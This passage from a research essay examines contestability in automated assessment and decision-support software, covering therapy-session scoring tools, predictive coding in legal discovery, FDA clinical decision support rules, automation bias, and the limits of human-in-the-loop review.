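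The study covered one site and a small group of volunteers, whom the authors thought likely to be more open to new methods than their colleagues. Some participants had never used the platform when they joined a focus group. Atkins and Imel were among the authors, so this study too was partly a company's evaluation of its own product.

### Automated assessment in 2025 and 2026

Da Silva and colleagues searched nine databases up to May 2026 and found 73 sources on artificial intelligence in the supervision and training of mental health professionals, most of them published since 2022. The sources cover software that scores sessions, simulated patients for trainees to practise on, tools that draft feedback or summaries for supervisors, and analysis of large collections of session data. Many newer systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The research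 is concentrated in universities, in rich countries and in structured therapies.

The scores are still sometimes wrong. In one study in the review, automated empathy ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. In another, 85% of a system's feedback during practice was at least partly correct, and about 15% was wrong. Yet 84% of the participants considered the feedback accurate and 87% found it helpful, so most users can be satisfied with feedback that contains a fair number of errors.

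Lyssn has extended its scoring from motivational interviewing to cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on a client's thoughts and behaviour. Lyssn's *Predicting CBT fidelity like a human* describes the company's model as "indistinguishable from an average human rater" on the total score of a standard rating scale and on most of its items. Even if the company's claim is correct, therapists could dispute the model's scores, because human raters often disagree with each other. The scores are also likely to be as hard to trace as CORE-MI's empathy score, because the model predicts them from the text of an entire session.

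Lyssn's case for automation rests largely on cost. Its paper *Predicting MI fidelity like a human* says that having people label a session usually costs more than the counselling itself. If so, careful reviews of disputed scores would be expensive too.

Researchers connected with the company have also done preparatory work in community mental health services. Creed, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge and attitudes toward an artificial intelligence based fidelity measurement*, held focus groups with 18 therapists and 12 clinical leaders to find out whether services could feasibly adopt an automated scoring tool for cognitive behavioural therapy. *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health* (Creed, Salama and colleagues, 2022) sets out the protocol for a larger project that followed. Da Silva and colleagues point out that it is a plan and not a completed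 trial of whether the feedback works.

There is better evidence that feedback can change how people talk. In an experiment with ClientBot, a simulated client built by members of the same research group, 151 people with no training as therapists practised by text. Those who received automated feedback used 91% more reflections than the comparison group, and 76% more after the feedback stopped. This result covers only one behaviour, however, and relies on software to identify it. Da Silva and colleagues warn that if a system both trains people and scores them, some of their improvement may come from learning to match its criteria.

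There is another reason to care about novices who accept their scores. If the software consistently undervalues a good way of responding to clients, an experienced counsellor might notice and carry on as before, but a beginner who trusts the software might drop the habit. Her scores would then rise, and it would look to her supervisor as if the training had worked. With no low score left to dispute, the mistake would be very hard to discover.

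Other groups are building on the same idea. In *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, Malins, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) assessed a 10-week programme for therapists who treat anxiety and depression. They define deliberate practice as using "objective, corrective feedback" to find and improve a therapist's individual weaknesses, which assumes that the feedback is right. *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (2026) compares human and automated coding for people who run prevention programmes with teenagers and need many of the same conversational skills as therapists.

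Automated scoring seems to have had limited reach in ordinary clinics. In *Characterizing Fidelity Monitoring Practices in Community Behavioral Health Care* (2025), about two-thirds of the American behavioural health workers surveyed reported that their agency monitored which practices staff delivered. The methods included clinicians' own reports, reviews of patients' charts and site visits. But *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools* noted in 2023 that several automated tools had already entered practice, including one that uses chat messages between therapist and patient to recommend topics for the next session.

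### Can a therapist dispute a score today?

There appears to be no public evidence that any automated assessment tool now in use gives therapists a formal way to dispute a score. Apart from the comment features, the 2024 account of Lyssn's platform describes no way to mark a score as disputed or to have it changed if the counsellor is right. Counsellors' comments did lead to an automatic session summary that helps with paperwork.

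The lack of any mention of a complaints procedure in the published work is fairly weak evidence that the products don't have one. There is little reason for a paper on whether counsellors like a platform to describe such a procedure, and a company may add features without publishing anything about them. Clinics can also deal with disputes outside the software. If a counsellor persuades her supervisor to disregard a score, she has contested it successfully even though the score on the screen doesn't change. But, as with an override, the next counsellor may encounter the same error.

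Da Silva and colleagues recommend that training programmes set up procedures for human review of automated feedback, for supporting trainees, and for referring clinical risks and uncertain cases to a supervisor. Routine review could catch errors that a novice would never report because she trusts her score. But review alone does not give her a say, because a supervisor could review the feedback without asking her what happened in the session.

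## How did the idea reach software for lawyers and doctors?

In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) applied contestability to software that advises professionals. All three worked at the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, and they credited a 2017 paper by Hirsch and colleagues with setting out contestability as a design objective. They first posted their paper online in January 2019, and that year's abstract used software that helps doctors make decisions as its example. The version published as a book chapter in 2020 instead used predictive coding, machine-learning software that predicts which documents are relevant to a lawsuit.

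The move from therapy to law changed who was supposed to challenge the software. A counsellor who gets a CORE-MI report both uses the software and is evaluated by it. A lawyer who uses predictive coding is only a user, and the results matter most to her client and the people on the other side of the case. Hirsch and colleagues wanted to protect professionals from automated judgments of their work, while the Berkeley researchers mainly wanted professionals to keep thinking for themselves when they used automated advice.

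### Three difficulties with predictions in expert work

In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan identify three difficulties with predictive systems in expert work. One is that no expert wrote the rules, which the system derives from data on past cases. With an older system such as MYCIN, an expert could read a rule and object to it.

This matters more when checking a prediction takes expert judgment. If software predicts that a patient will return to hospital within thirty days, the admission records will show whether it was right, but if it predicts that she has pneumonia, somebody with medical training has to judge. Kluttz and colleagues place expert systems in the second group. Disagreements about these predictions, and about CORE-MI's empathy score, are harder to settle because the evidence against the software is often an expert's opinion.

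The next difficulty is opacity. Some models, such as a decision tree with only a few questions, are fairly easy to follow, but neural networks and ensembles, which combine many models, are much harder. An expert who can't read the rules has to guess at them by comparing the system's inputs with its outputs.

The third difficulty, which makes this guesswork less reliable, is that a system's behaviour can vary from one case to the next and change over time, so the same person can get a different result later. If a lawyer learns during one lawsuit that her software ranks short emails too low, she can't assume that it will do so in the next lawsuit, because she will train it on different documents. The difficulty is smaller if the developers stop updating a model, because it will then normally give the same answer to the same input, and users can gradually learn how it behaves.

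### Why transparency and explanation seemed insufficient

People had usually responded to these difficulties by asking for more transparency. Kluttz and colleagues point out that the word covers several kinds of openness and illustrate them with American law. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to tell the public about new systems of personal records. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request documents that show how an agency makes its decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the main reasons for the refusal.

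Some privacy laws let people correct the data behind a decision, which is a limited kind of contestability. A loan applicant could use such a law to remove a debt that was never hers, but not to argue that the lender gives too much weight to debts in general.

Kluttz and colleagues assess the case for explanations using a review by Tim Miller (not the Miller who developed ATTENDING) of more than 200 social-science articles. Miller found that people's explanations are causal, contrastive, selective and social, and Kluttz and colleagues argue that machine learning has trouble with all four.

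Their example is a model that classifies a patient's risk of breast cancer as low, medium or high. A causal explanation gives the reasons for a "high" classification, but not what put the patient at risk, because the model works from correlations. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for "high" instead of "medium". They think this suits such models better because the possible classifications are fixed. Explanations are also selective, as when a doctor gives a patient a few main reasons. If a model uses 500 features, a patient would learn almost nothing from a list of them all, and the few that matter may differ between patients. Finally, explanations are social because they pass knowledge from one person to another, which is hard when the features interact in complicated ways.

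The authors also note that research has not settled whether explanations lead to correct decisions. People decided better with explanations in some studies and worse in others. The authors conclude that critical engagement with these systems needs "something stronger than transparency and explainability".

Much of this argument counts against contestability too. A doctor can't challenge the "high" classification effectively without some idea of what produced it, and if nobody can usefully explain a model with 500 features, nobody can easily challenge its reasoning. The better argument for contestability is that the machine should also learn from the professional. Suppose the explanation shows that the model relied on an old scan, and the doctor recognises that the scan belongs to another patient. The explanation helps her spot the error, but she also needs a way to correct it. The chapter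 says that "Contestability allows professionals, not just data, to train systems", and it calls for this to happen during ordinary use of the software, not only through a separate appeal.

### How predictive coding works

The chapter uses predictive coding as its example but says little about how the software works. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can ask the other for relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. In *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice*, Endo (2018) imagines an employee who sues a multinational company for discrimination. The average corporate worker sends or receives more than 100 emails a day, so a year of emails from three supervisors can exceed 100,000 documents. Paying lawyers to read them all could cost more than the claim is worth.

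Predictive coding reduces the reading in four steps:

1. Lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or not relevant. This sample is called the seed set.
2. The software learns from the labels and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. Somebody sets a cut-off. Lawyers usually review documents above it before handing them over, and set aside the documents below it.
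4. Lawyers read a random sample of the documents below the cut-off to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed.

In practice, lawyers may repeat the early steps, correcting the software's predictions and training it again.

Suppose Endo's employee claims the company denied her a promotion because of her age. The numbers in this example are invented. The company's lawyers label a seed set, and the software gives each of the other 100,000 documents a score between 0 and 1. The lawyers review the 12,000 documents that score at least 0.5, the cut-off, and find that 8,000 are relevant. They then read a random sample of 1,100 of the 88,000 documents below the cut-off and find 25 relevant ones. This suggests that the software missed about 88,000 × 25 / 1,100 = 2,000 relevant documents. Recall, the share of relevant documents found, is therefore about 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000), or 80%.

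The employee's lawyer might argue for a lower cut-off:

| Cut-off | Documents to review | Relevant documents found | Relevant documents missed (estimate) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 30,000 | 9,200 | 800 | 92% |

The lower cut-off would produce another 1,200 relevant documents, but the company's lawyers would have to read another 18,000 to find them. At 50 documents an hour, that is 360 hours of work. The software can't determine whether this is worthwhile, because that depends on how much the missing documents might matter and who pays for the search.

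A lawyer could also contest the sample size. Because only 25 of the 1,100 documents were relevant, chance has a large effect on the estimate. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,400 to 2,900 missed documents, which puts recall between about 73% and 85%. A larger sample would narrow the range.

*Empirical Evaluations of Seed Set Selection Strategies for Predictive Coding* (2019) describes the seed set as the foundation of the model and notes that the number of documents in it and their content affect the results. If the company's lawyers took most of the seed set from formal personnel files, the software might do badly on the casual emails in which supervisors said what they really thought.

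The most serious dispute might be over the labels. Suppose the company's lawyers marked emails as relevant only if they mentioned age outright. An email saying that the sales team needed "fresh energy" would count as irrelevant. If there were 3,000 such emails, the employee would receive 8,000 of the 13,000 relevant documents, or 62%. But the company's lawyers could still honestly report a recall of 80%, because they would judge the final sample by the same narrow standard. The check in step 4 can show only whether the software applied the lawyers' idea of relevance, not whether that idea was right.

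The company's lawyers could change any of these choices themselves. The employee's lawyer could challenge them only if she knew about them and understood their effects. Endo observes that predictive coding generally does not explain its outputs, let alone in a way that connects to the legal issues in the case. A litigant must either trust the process or pay for an expert, who could cost as much as a small claim is worth. Endo therefore worries that even an accurate and inexpensive search could harm people's ability to understand and take part in their own cases. He also recognises that without some such technology, the employee might not be able to afford her case.

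### What legal professionals said about the software

*AI, Professionals, and Professional Work* (Mulligan and Kluttz, 2019), presented at We Robot, a conference on robotics, law and policy, described an ongoing study of software for lawyers. Mulligan and Kluttz were interviewing representatives of the companies that develop and sell it, and legal professionals who decide whether and how to use it. They argued that governance should put lawyers and software in "deeper conversation", so that lawyers could understand or challenge the system without going outside it. They published a full article, *Automated Decision Support Technologies and the Legal Profession*, in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*.

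In *Who needs imagination?*, Lurie and Mulligan (2021) put the number of interviews at 20. They refer readers to that article for details of their methods, so the two papers probably draw on the same research. They interviewed American legal professionals who designed, used or bought the software. They also watched 15 hours of training videos.

The researchers found that lawyers showed little curiosity about how the software worked. A consultant told them, "As soon as it's software, nobody questions it", and a senior partner said his colleagues treated it as magic. Several interviewees who were leaders in using the technology, by their own account or others', suggested that the researchers talk to someone else at their firm. Some of them turned out to know a good deal as the conversation went on.

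The training did little to encourage questions. About three-quarters of the main training video from Relativity, the industry leader, covered how to navigate the interface rather than how the technology works or where it fails. Craig Ball, who writes training materials, recalled a colleague who compared herself to an airline passenger, who doesn't need to know how planes stay in the air. He replied that this was fine for passengers but not for pilots.

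Lurie and Mulligan attribute the lack of curiosity partly to a new division of labour, in which lawyers choose the inputs and review the outputs but leave the technical questions to vendors and specialist consultants. One such specialist said he had almost never seen a statistical measure in a discovery agreement that could withstand basic scrutiny. He may be right, but his remark implied a need for expertise that his firm sold.

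Money and court rules also discourage questions. A 2012 study by the research organisation RAND found that predictive coding could cut discovery costs by up to 70%, and clients who want those savings increasingly choose the software themselves. A federal judge first approved the technology in 2012, and since then courts have mostly accepted whatever process the two sides agree on. In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), the judge saw no reason for courts to supervise how a party trains its software unless there is good cause, such as gross negligence or a failure to hand over documents that are known or likely to exist. The employee may therefore need to point to missing documents before she can find out why they are missing.

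These interviews weaken one of the assumptions behind contestability. Predictive coding already gives lawyers a lot of control. They supply the training examples, can see every prediction, and can change the inputs to see what happens. Yet few of the interviewees seem to have used this control to question the software. Lurie and Mulligan suggest that the control may even have satisfied their curiosity too easily, by leading them to believe they understood the system. If so, giving lawyers better tools for questioning the software would not be enough to make them question it.

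The software did not rate the lawyers' performance or directly control their careers, and Lurie and Mulligan think this may have made the lawyers less interested in understanding it. A counsellor who gets a low score from therapy software has a personal reason to ask why, but a lawyer can often do her job without knowing why the software gave an email a low rank. However, 20 interviews, several with people who sell software or advice, can't show how common these attitudes are in the profession. The interviews also took place before chatbots such as ChatGPT made many lawyers think harder about machine errors.

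### The American rule on software for doctors

Kluttz and colleagues saw American medical law as friendlier to contestability. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, so its makers do not need to go through the FDA's device approval process. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* set out, the software has to meet four conditions:

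- It must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from diagnostic tests on samples.
- Its purpose must be to display, analyse or print medical information.
- Its purpose must be to support a health professional, or give her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It must be intended to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

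The last condition matters most here. Suppose a program recommends a blood thinner and shows the doctor the patient's test results and the clinical guideline behind the advice. She can check both and decide whether the guideline fits this patient. Software that gave only the drug's name would probably not qualify.

Kluttz and colleagues took the rule as evidence that Congress preferred human expert reasoning, and argued that contestable systems would fit it well. They found a similar attitude in the courts. In a 1981 case about a plane crash, the pilots had relied on a badly designed chart. An appeals court held that they could not reasonably follow the chart's graphics while ignoring the words and figures beside them, and it divided the fault instead of placing it all on the chart's maker.

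The exemption is still in force, although the FDA now interprets it differently. The agency's current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued another version on 29 January. Its commissioner presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment.

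According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will ease its enforcement of the device rules for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. This change affects how easily a doctor can disagree with the software. A single recommendation can be convenient, especially if there is only one sensible option, but the doctor has to think of the alternatives herself. She may find it harder to ask the contrastive question, why this treatment and not another, unless the software shows what it rejected.

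The rule also requires less than contestability. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state its intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how its makers developed and validated the algorithm. These facts help a doctor judge whether the software suits her patients in general. To dispute its advice about one patient, she would also need to know which of that patient's details led to it. The exemption requires that she be able to review the advice, but not that she be able to correct the software or tell its developers why she disagreed.

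Much of the protection therefore depends on doctors reviewing the advice. If a busy doctor doesn't, the exemption has removed the regulator's check without the doctor's replacing it. The four conditions also give patients no role. They cover advice to health professionals, and the FDA says its existing policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers. A patient may benefit if her doctor questions bad advice, but she has to rely on the doctor to do it.

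### What would a contestable tool look like?

The Berkeley researchers took their design principles from the psychotherapy paper, but restated its four strategies as three and dropped the training modules without saying why. Perhaps they thought the software could do some of the teaching, since they argue that contestable design lets people learn through use. But the later interviews suggest that they should have kept training, because lawyers' existing training covered operating the software much more than judging it.

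Kluttz and colleagues then pointed to tools that could form part of a contestable system. One was Google's What-If Tool, which lets people change data to see how a model's output changes, compare models, or test the effect of a fairness requirement. In the discrimination case, a lawyer with a similar tool could replace "fresh energy" with "younger staff" in an email and see whether the email's score rose. A large rise would suggest that the software recognised direct references to age but missed hints.

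LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains one prediction at a time. For an email, it creates many copies with some words removed and records how the model being explained scores each one. It then fits a simpler model to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses it to list a few words that raised or lowered the email's score. A related method, SP-LIME, selects representative examples to give people a broader idea of how the model being explained behaves. A lawyer should still be careful, because a simple model that works well for one email and its altered copies may be wrong about other emails.

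Both tools mainly provide information. The paper acknowledged that professionals could use them well only as part of an interactive interface. If LIME showed the lawyer that the word "sales" had pushed the email down the ranking, she would need to be able to relabel the email, retrain the model and check which other emails had moved.

The chapter also describes research on letting experts refine a model while developers are building it, or question a finished model as they use it. Early involvement can prevent mistakes from spreading, but nobody can foresee every problem. Later involvement catches errors in real cases, but professionals then have less time to deal with them.

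The paper's most modest proposal is that professionals should set the thresholds, which should stay visible to users. In the invented lawsuit, the lawyers would see the likely cost and number of missed documents and have to choose between 0.5 and 0.3 themselves, rather than simply accept the vendor's default. This would be fairly cheap to build, and it would make clear that somebody had chosen to miss more documents to save money.

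Kluttz and colleagues did not claim to have tested a complete system of this kind. They wrote that "Contestable design is a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques to deploy", and expected the right information and interactions to differ between fields and situations. The tools they described existed or were under development, but the chapter provides no evidence that professionals would make better decisions with them.

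### Whose interests would professionals defend?

Kluttz and colleagues saw professionals as a possible source of governance for these systems because professionals are well placed to keep attention on values. But professionals have their own interests. Simon et al., in *Lola v Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession*, discuss how the legal field perpetuates its "self-regulating monopoly". A lawyer might object to software because it makes mistakes, or because it reduces the hours she can bill. A doctor might override a recommendation because it is wrong for the patient, or because following it would mean giving up a profitable procedure. A system that simply gives more weight to professional objections could strengthen self-interested objections along with valid ones.

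Litigation poses a further problem because lawyers have to act for one side. If the emails about "fresh energy" would help the employee win, the company's lawyers have little incentive to search for them below the cut-off, just as a counsellor has little incentive to report an error that raised her score. Lurie and Mulligan's interviewees were generally unconcerned about relevant documents the software had missed. They worried much more about accidentally disclosing privileged documents, such as confidential advice to a client, even though the two sides usually agree in advance that they can take these back. One interviewee asked how a client could cheaply "inflict the greatest amount of pain to the other side" through discovery.

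This isn't always misconduct, because a lawyer is supposed to favour her client within the rules. But it means giving her more control over the software mainly protects her client, so the employee on the other side needs some control too.

Kluttz and colleagues partly anticipated this concern. They wanted contestable systems to support the interests of the people subject to decisions as well as those of users and designers, and they thought professional ethics and law would still be necessary. They also suggested that software could remind professionals of their responsibilities. But they wrote that contestability could "ideally" support engagement between users and decision subjects, and nearly all of their design suggestions were for professionals.

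Lawyers' partisanship could be useful if both sides could question the software. The employee's lawyer has a strong incentive to look for missed documents, and could ask for a lower cut-off, a larger sample or a broader definition of relevance. One of Lurie and Mulligan's interviewees said he would want to adjust the other side's settings only so that he could "trust and verify" what it produced. But such access might reveal how the company's lawyers were preparing their case, and Endo cites an argument that the law may protect seed sets for that reason. Access would also do little to help an employee who couldn't afford an expert to interpret the results.

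Endo's own remedy is for courts to adapt the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case on how much procedure is needed for fairness, so that judges would explicitly weigh how predictive coding affects people's ability to participate. A judge could then consider the employee's difficulty in understanding the search alongside its accuracy and cost, even if the company's lawyers were satisfied with the software.

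## Why was a human in the loop not enough?

Human-in-the-loop review looks like a simple answer to software that misjudges a counselling session or ranks an important email too low. The people who argued for contestability between 2017 and 2019 thought that it would not be enough. The case for their view draws on several works and has five premises:

1. Reviewers tend to defer to machines.
2. Reviewers have little basis for disagreeing with an output if they can't see how the machine reached it.
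3. Reviewers take the blame for failures that they had little power to prevent.
4. The reviewer is often not the person whom the decision is about, and lacks that person's knowledge.
5. Review begins only after somebody else has chosen the data, the measures and the thresholds.

Experiments support some of these premises, while others rest mainly on reasoning. Even if all five are true, they show only that review is insufficient, not that giving people a way to challenge the system would fix the problem.

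### Reviewers often defer to the machine

Automation bias is the best-studied part of the argument. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it erodes people's ability to keep meaningful control of an AI system. It can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission), as when a doctor orders a treatment because a computer has misread a test. It can also lead them to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

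*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on this tendency, focusing on healthcare. According to Goddard's doctoral thesis, which reports the review in detail, the search produced 13,821 papers, of which 74 met the criteria. Four healthcare studies were similar enough to combine. In these, people who received wrong advice from software were 26% more likely to make an incorrect decision than people who worked without it (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

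The 26% is a relative increase. If 40 out of 100 doctors would misread a heart tracing by themselves, about 50 would misread it after seeing wrong advice, so most of those mistakes would have happened without the advice.

Three of the four studies tested doctors on heart tracings. In one of them, 17 of 56 junior doctors who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who saw no reading. The fourth study asked nurses to find errors in medication orders. The nurses preferred computer-generated orders to handwritten ones but were less likely to spot errors in the computer-generated ones. Goddard describes the combined estimate as small and indicative. The four studies date from 1995 to 2009, so the estimate is a better guide to whether the effect exists than to how large it is with current software.

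Other experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, but made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

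| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, which fits the impression from the CORE-MI interviews that novices were more ready to accept their scores. But even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions didn't come from a real product, and the figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without them. The figures therefore show what can happen, but not how often it happens in hospitals.

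Large language models may also produce automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used such a model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident text may make the bias more likely, but the studies it covers had not tested this directly.

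More accurate software does not necessarily solve the problem, because the person supervising it may become less likely to catch the errors that remain. Goddard cites studies, mainly from aviation, in which people monitored a system less carefully because it was highly but not perfectly reliable. A supervisor who has checked 200 scores and found them all correct has little reason to look hard at the next one.

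However, people do not always defer to software. Goddard found that most studies reported better decisions overall when people had help from software, and that some found no automation bias. In one study that found none, reviewers could easily dismiss the software's false alarms because these looked different from the mistakes people make.

Human reviewers can also add errors by rejecting a machine's advice too quickly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) discusses research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a program's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasts of what people will do. Reviewers may also apply their doubts unevenly, which can add unfairness. The paper cites a study of Kentucky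 bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### Reviewers may have too little to go on

A reviewer who distrusts a score still needs a reason to change it. Kluttz and colleagues worried that experts would have to guess at an opaque model's reasoning. A supervisor who sees only that a counsellor scored 2.1 for empathy has too little information even to guess, so he can only accept the number or replace it with his own impression of her.

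This premise conflates an account of the machine's reasoning with independent evidence about the case. A reviewer might lack either, and the second may matter more. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool didn't explain its scores or show the inputs behind them, but the workers heard the calls themselves and could look up the county's records on the family, so they could form a view of the case without knowing how the model worked.

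De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if the tool had displayed its inputs, the workers might have noticed when these were wrong, or might have trusted the summary and stopped consulting the records. They also cite research on Facebook's News Feed, in which explanations helped users understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct. The premise is therefore strongest for reviewers who see only a score. An organisation could fix much of this by giving reviewers the recording or the file, although they would also need time to use it.

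### Reviewers take the blame without having control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that people who operate automated systems often take the blame when these systems fail, even if they had limited control over what happened. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, questions the assurance that a human in the loop can always overrule automation.

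One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters and the designers had left the operators with misleading information.

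Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, which led to a stall. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but the warning started again whenever a pilot did so. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors on that model.

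Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this kind of blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover causes an accident, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

The same pattern appeared after one of Uber's self-driving Volvos killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. A preliminary investigation later found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that Volvo's own safety features, including automatic braking, were off while Uber's software was driving.

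Elish chose these cases to illustrate a concept, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, the manufacturer had already been found at fault after months of inquiry. Elish is concerned with American perceptions of blame, not legal liability. A supervisor who reviews therapy scores also has much more time than a pilot in a stalled aircraft.

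Kluttz and colleagues cite an earlier version of Elish's work when they warn that technology can reduce people's control and still leave them to bear the blame. This is a good reason to think nominal review is unfair to reviewers, but a weaker reason to think they will miss errors, because responsibility can make people more careful. *Check the box!*, a paper on automated personnel selection, cites flight simulations in which people were less prone to automation bias if they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But responsibility can only help if reviewers have the information and authority to act on their doubts.

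Fear of blame could also push a reviewer to follow the machine's score. A call worker who overrules a high score will have to explain why if a child is later hurt, but few people will question her for following a high score if the investigation finds nothing. A careful worker might then approve investigations she thinks are unnecessary, and her employer could still say that a human had made each decision.

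### Reviewers lack the knowledge of the person affected

The counsellor knew she had given so many orders because she was telling a drunk client not to drive home, but a supervisor who checked only the codes would not know this.

The call workers in Allegheny County had more information than such a supervisor, but they still decided whether to investigate a family without hearing from it in person, since a social worker visited only if they chose to investigate. Suppose a caller reports that a boy has missed a month of school, and the county's records don't show that he was in hospital. His mother could explain the absence in a minute, but her explanation isn't in the software's data, and the worker hasn't asked her for it.

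There is little direct evidence for this premise, but it is hard to deny that people often know relevant facts about their own lives. But they also have an interest in the outcome, and in child welfare, alerting a parent before anybody has checked on the child may be dangerous. The premise supports hearing from the person at some stage, though not always before the decision, and it does not support accepting whatever she says.

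### Review comes after the important choices

Somebody decides what a score should measure before a reviewer sees it. The developers of the Allegheny tool trained one model to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home and a second to predict whether the hotline would receive another call about the child. The tool displayed the highest score from either model for any child in the case. If the predicted risk of removal was at least 18 out of 20 for any child, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

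A call worker could overrule the result for one family, but this did not change the model or the threshold. She might reasonably question whether another call is a good sign of danger, since a family with a hostile neighbour could attract many calls without any abuse or neglect. If she sees this in one case, she can give the score less weight, but the tool will score the next such family the same way.

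Kluttz and colleagues cite the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who found that programmers sometimes alter government policy when they translate it into code. Administrators may not notice because they can't see the rules in the software. Reviewing individual decisions is a poor way to discover such a change. If a program applies the wrong income limit to every applicant for a benefit, each refusal will look consistent with the others.

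This premise is convincing if the reviewer can only accept or reject an output, but less so if she can report patterns to somebody with the power to change the system. However, an organisation that gives her that route and acts on her reports has already begun to make the system contestable.

### From checking outputs to designing for challenge

Kluttz and colleagues object to treating questions and challenges as "out-of-band activities" that happen outside the system, such as appeals or the handling of exceptions. In their view, people should be able to question a system while they use it, and the system should incorporate what they know.

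Suppose that CORE-MI transcribes a question incorrectly and lowers a counsellor's score. If she can challenge the score only outside the system, she waits for it to reach her personnel file and then writes to the clinic's management. A manager may remove the score months later, but the transcript stays wrong and nobody tells the developers. If she can challenge the score within the system, she marks the incorrect question in the report. Her supervisor listens to that part of the session and corrects the transcript, the software recalculates the score, and the developers receive the correction.

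This design responds to each of the five premises. Her mark gives the supervisor a reason to doubt the score and shows him which evidence to examine. His power to correct the score better matches his responsibility. The clinic hears what she knows about the session, and the developers can learn that their choices are causing trouble. These are reasons to expect the design to help, but they are not evidence that it does.

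Challenging a system's decisions from outside it has an advantage that Kluttz and colleagues give less attention. An appeals panel can be independent of the clinic and the developers, and can conclude that the clinic should stop using the software. A dispute button is unlikely to lead to that conclusion if the vendor decides which complaints to accept. Organisations may need both, with the button handling frequent mistakes quickly and the panel handling objections to the system as a whole.

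Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argued that people may lack the information they need to use a legal right to human intervention in an automated decision, and that the human who intervenes may introduce new biases. Almada concluded that developers must therefore provide for contestation at each stage of a system's life.

### Comparing review with disputes

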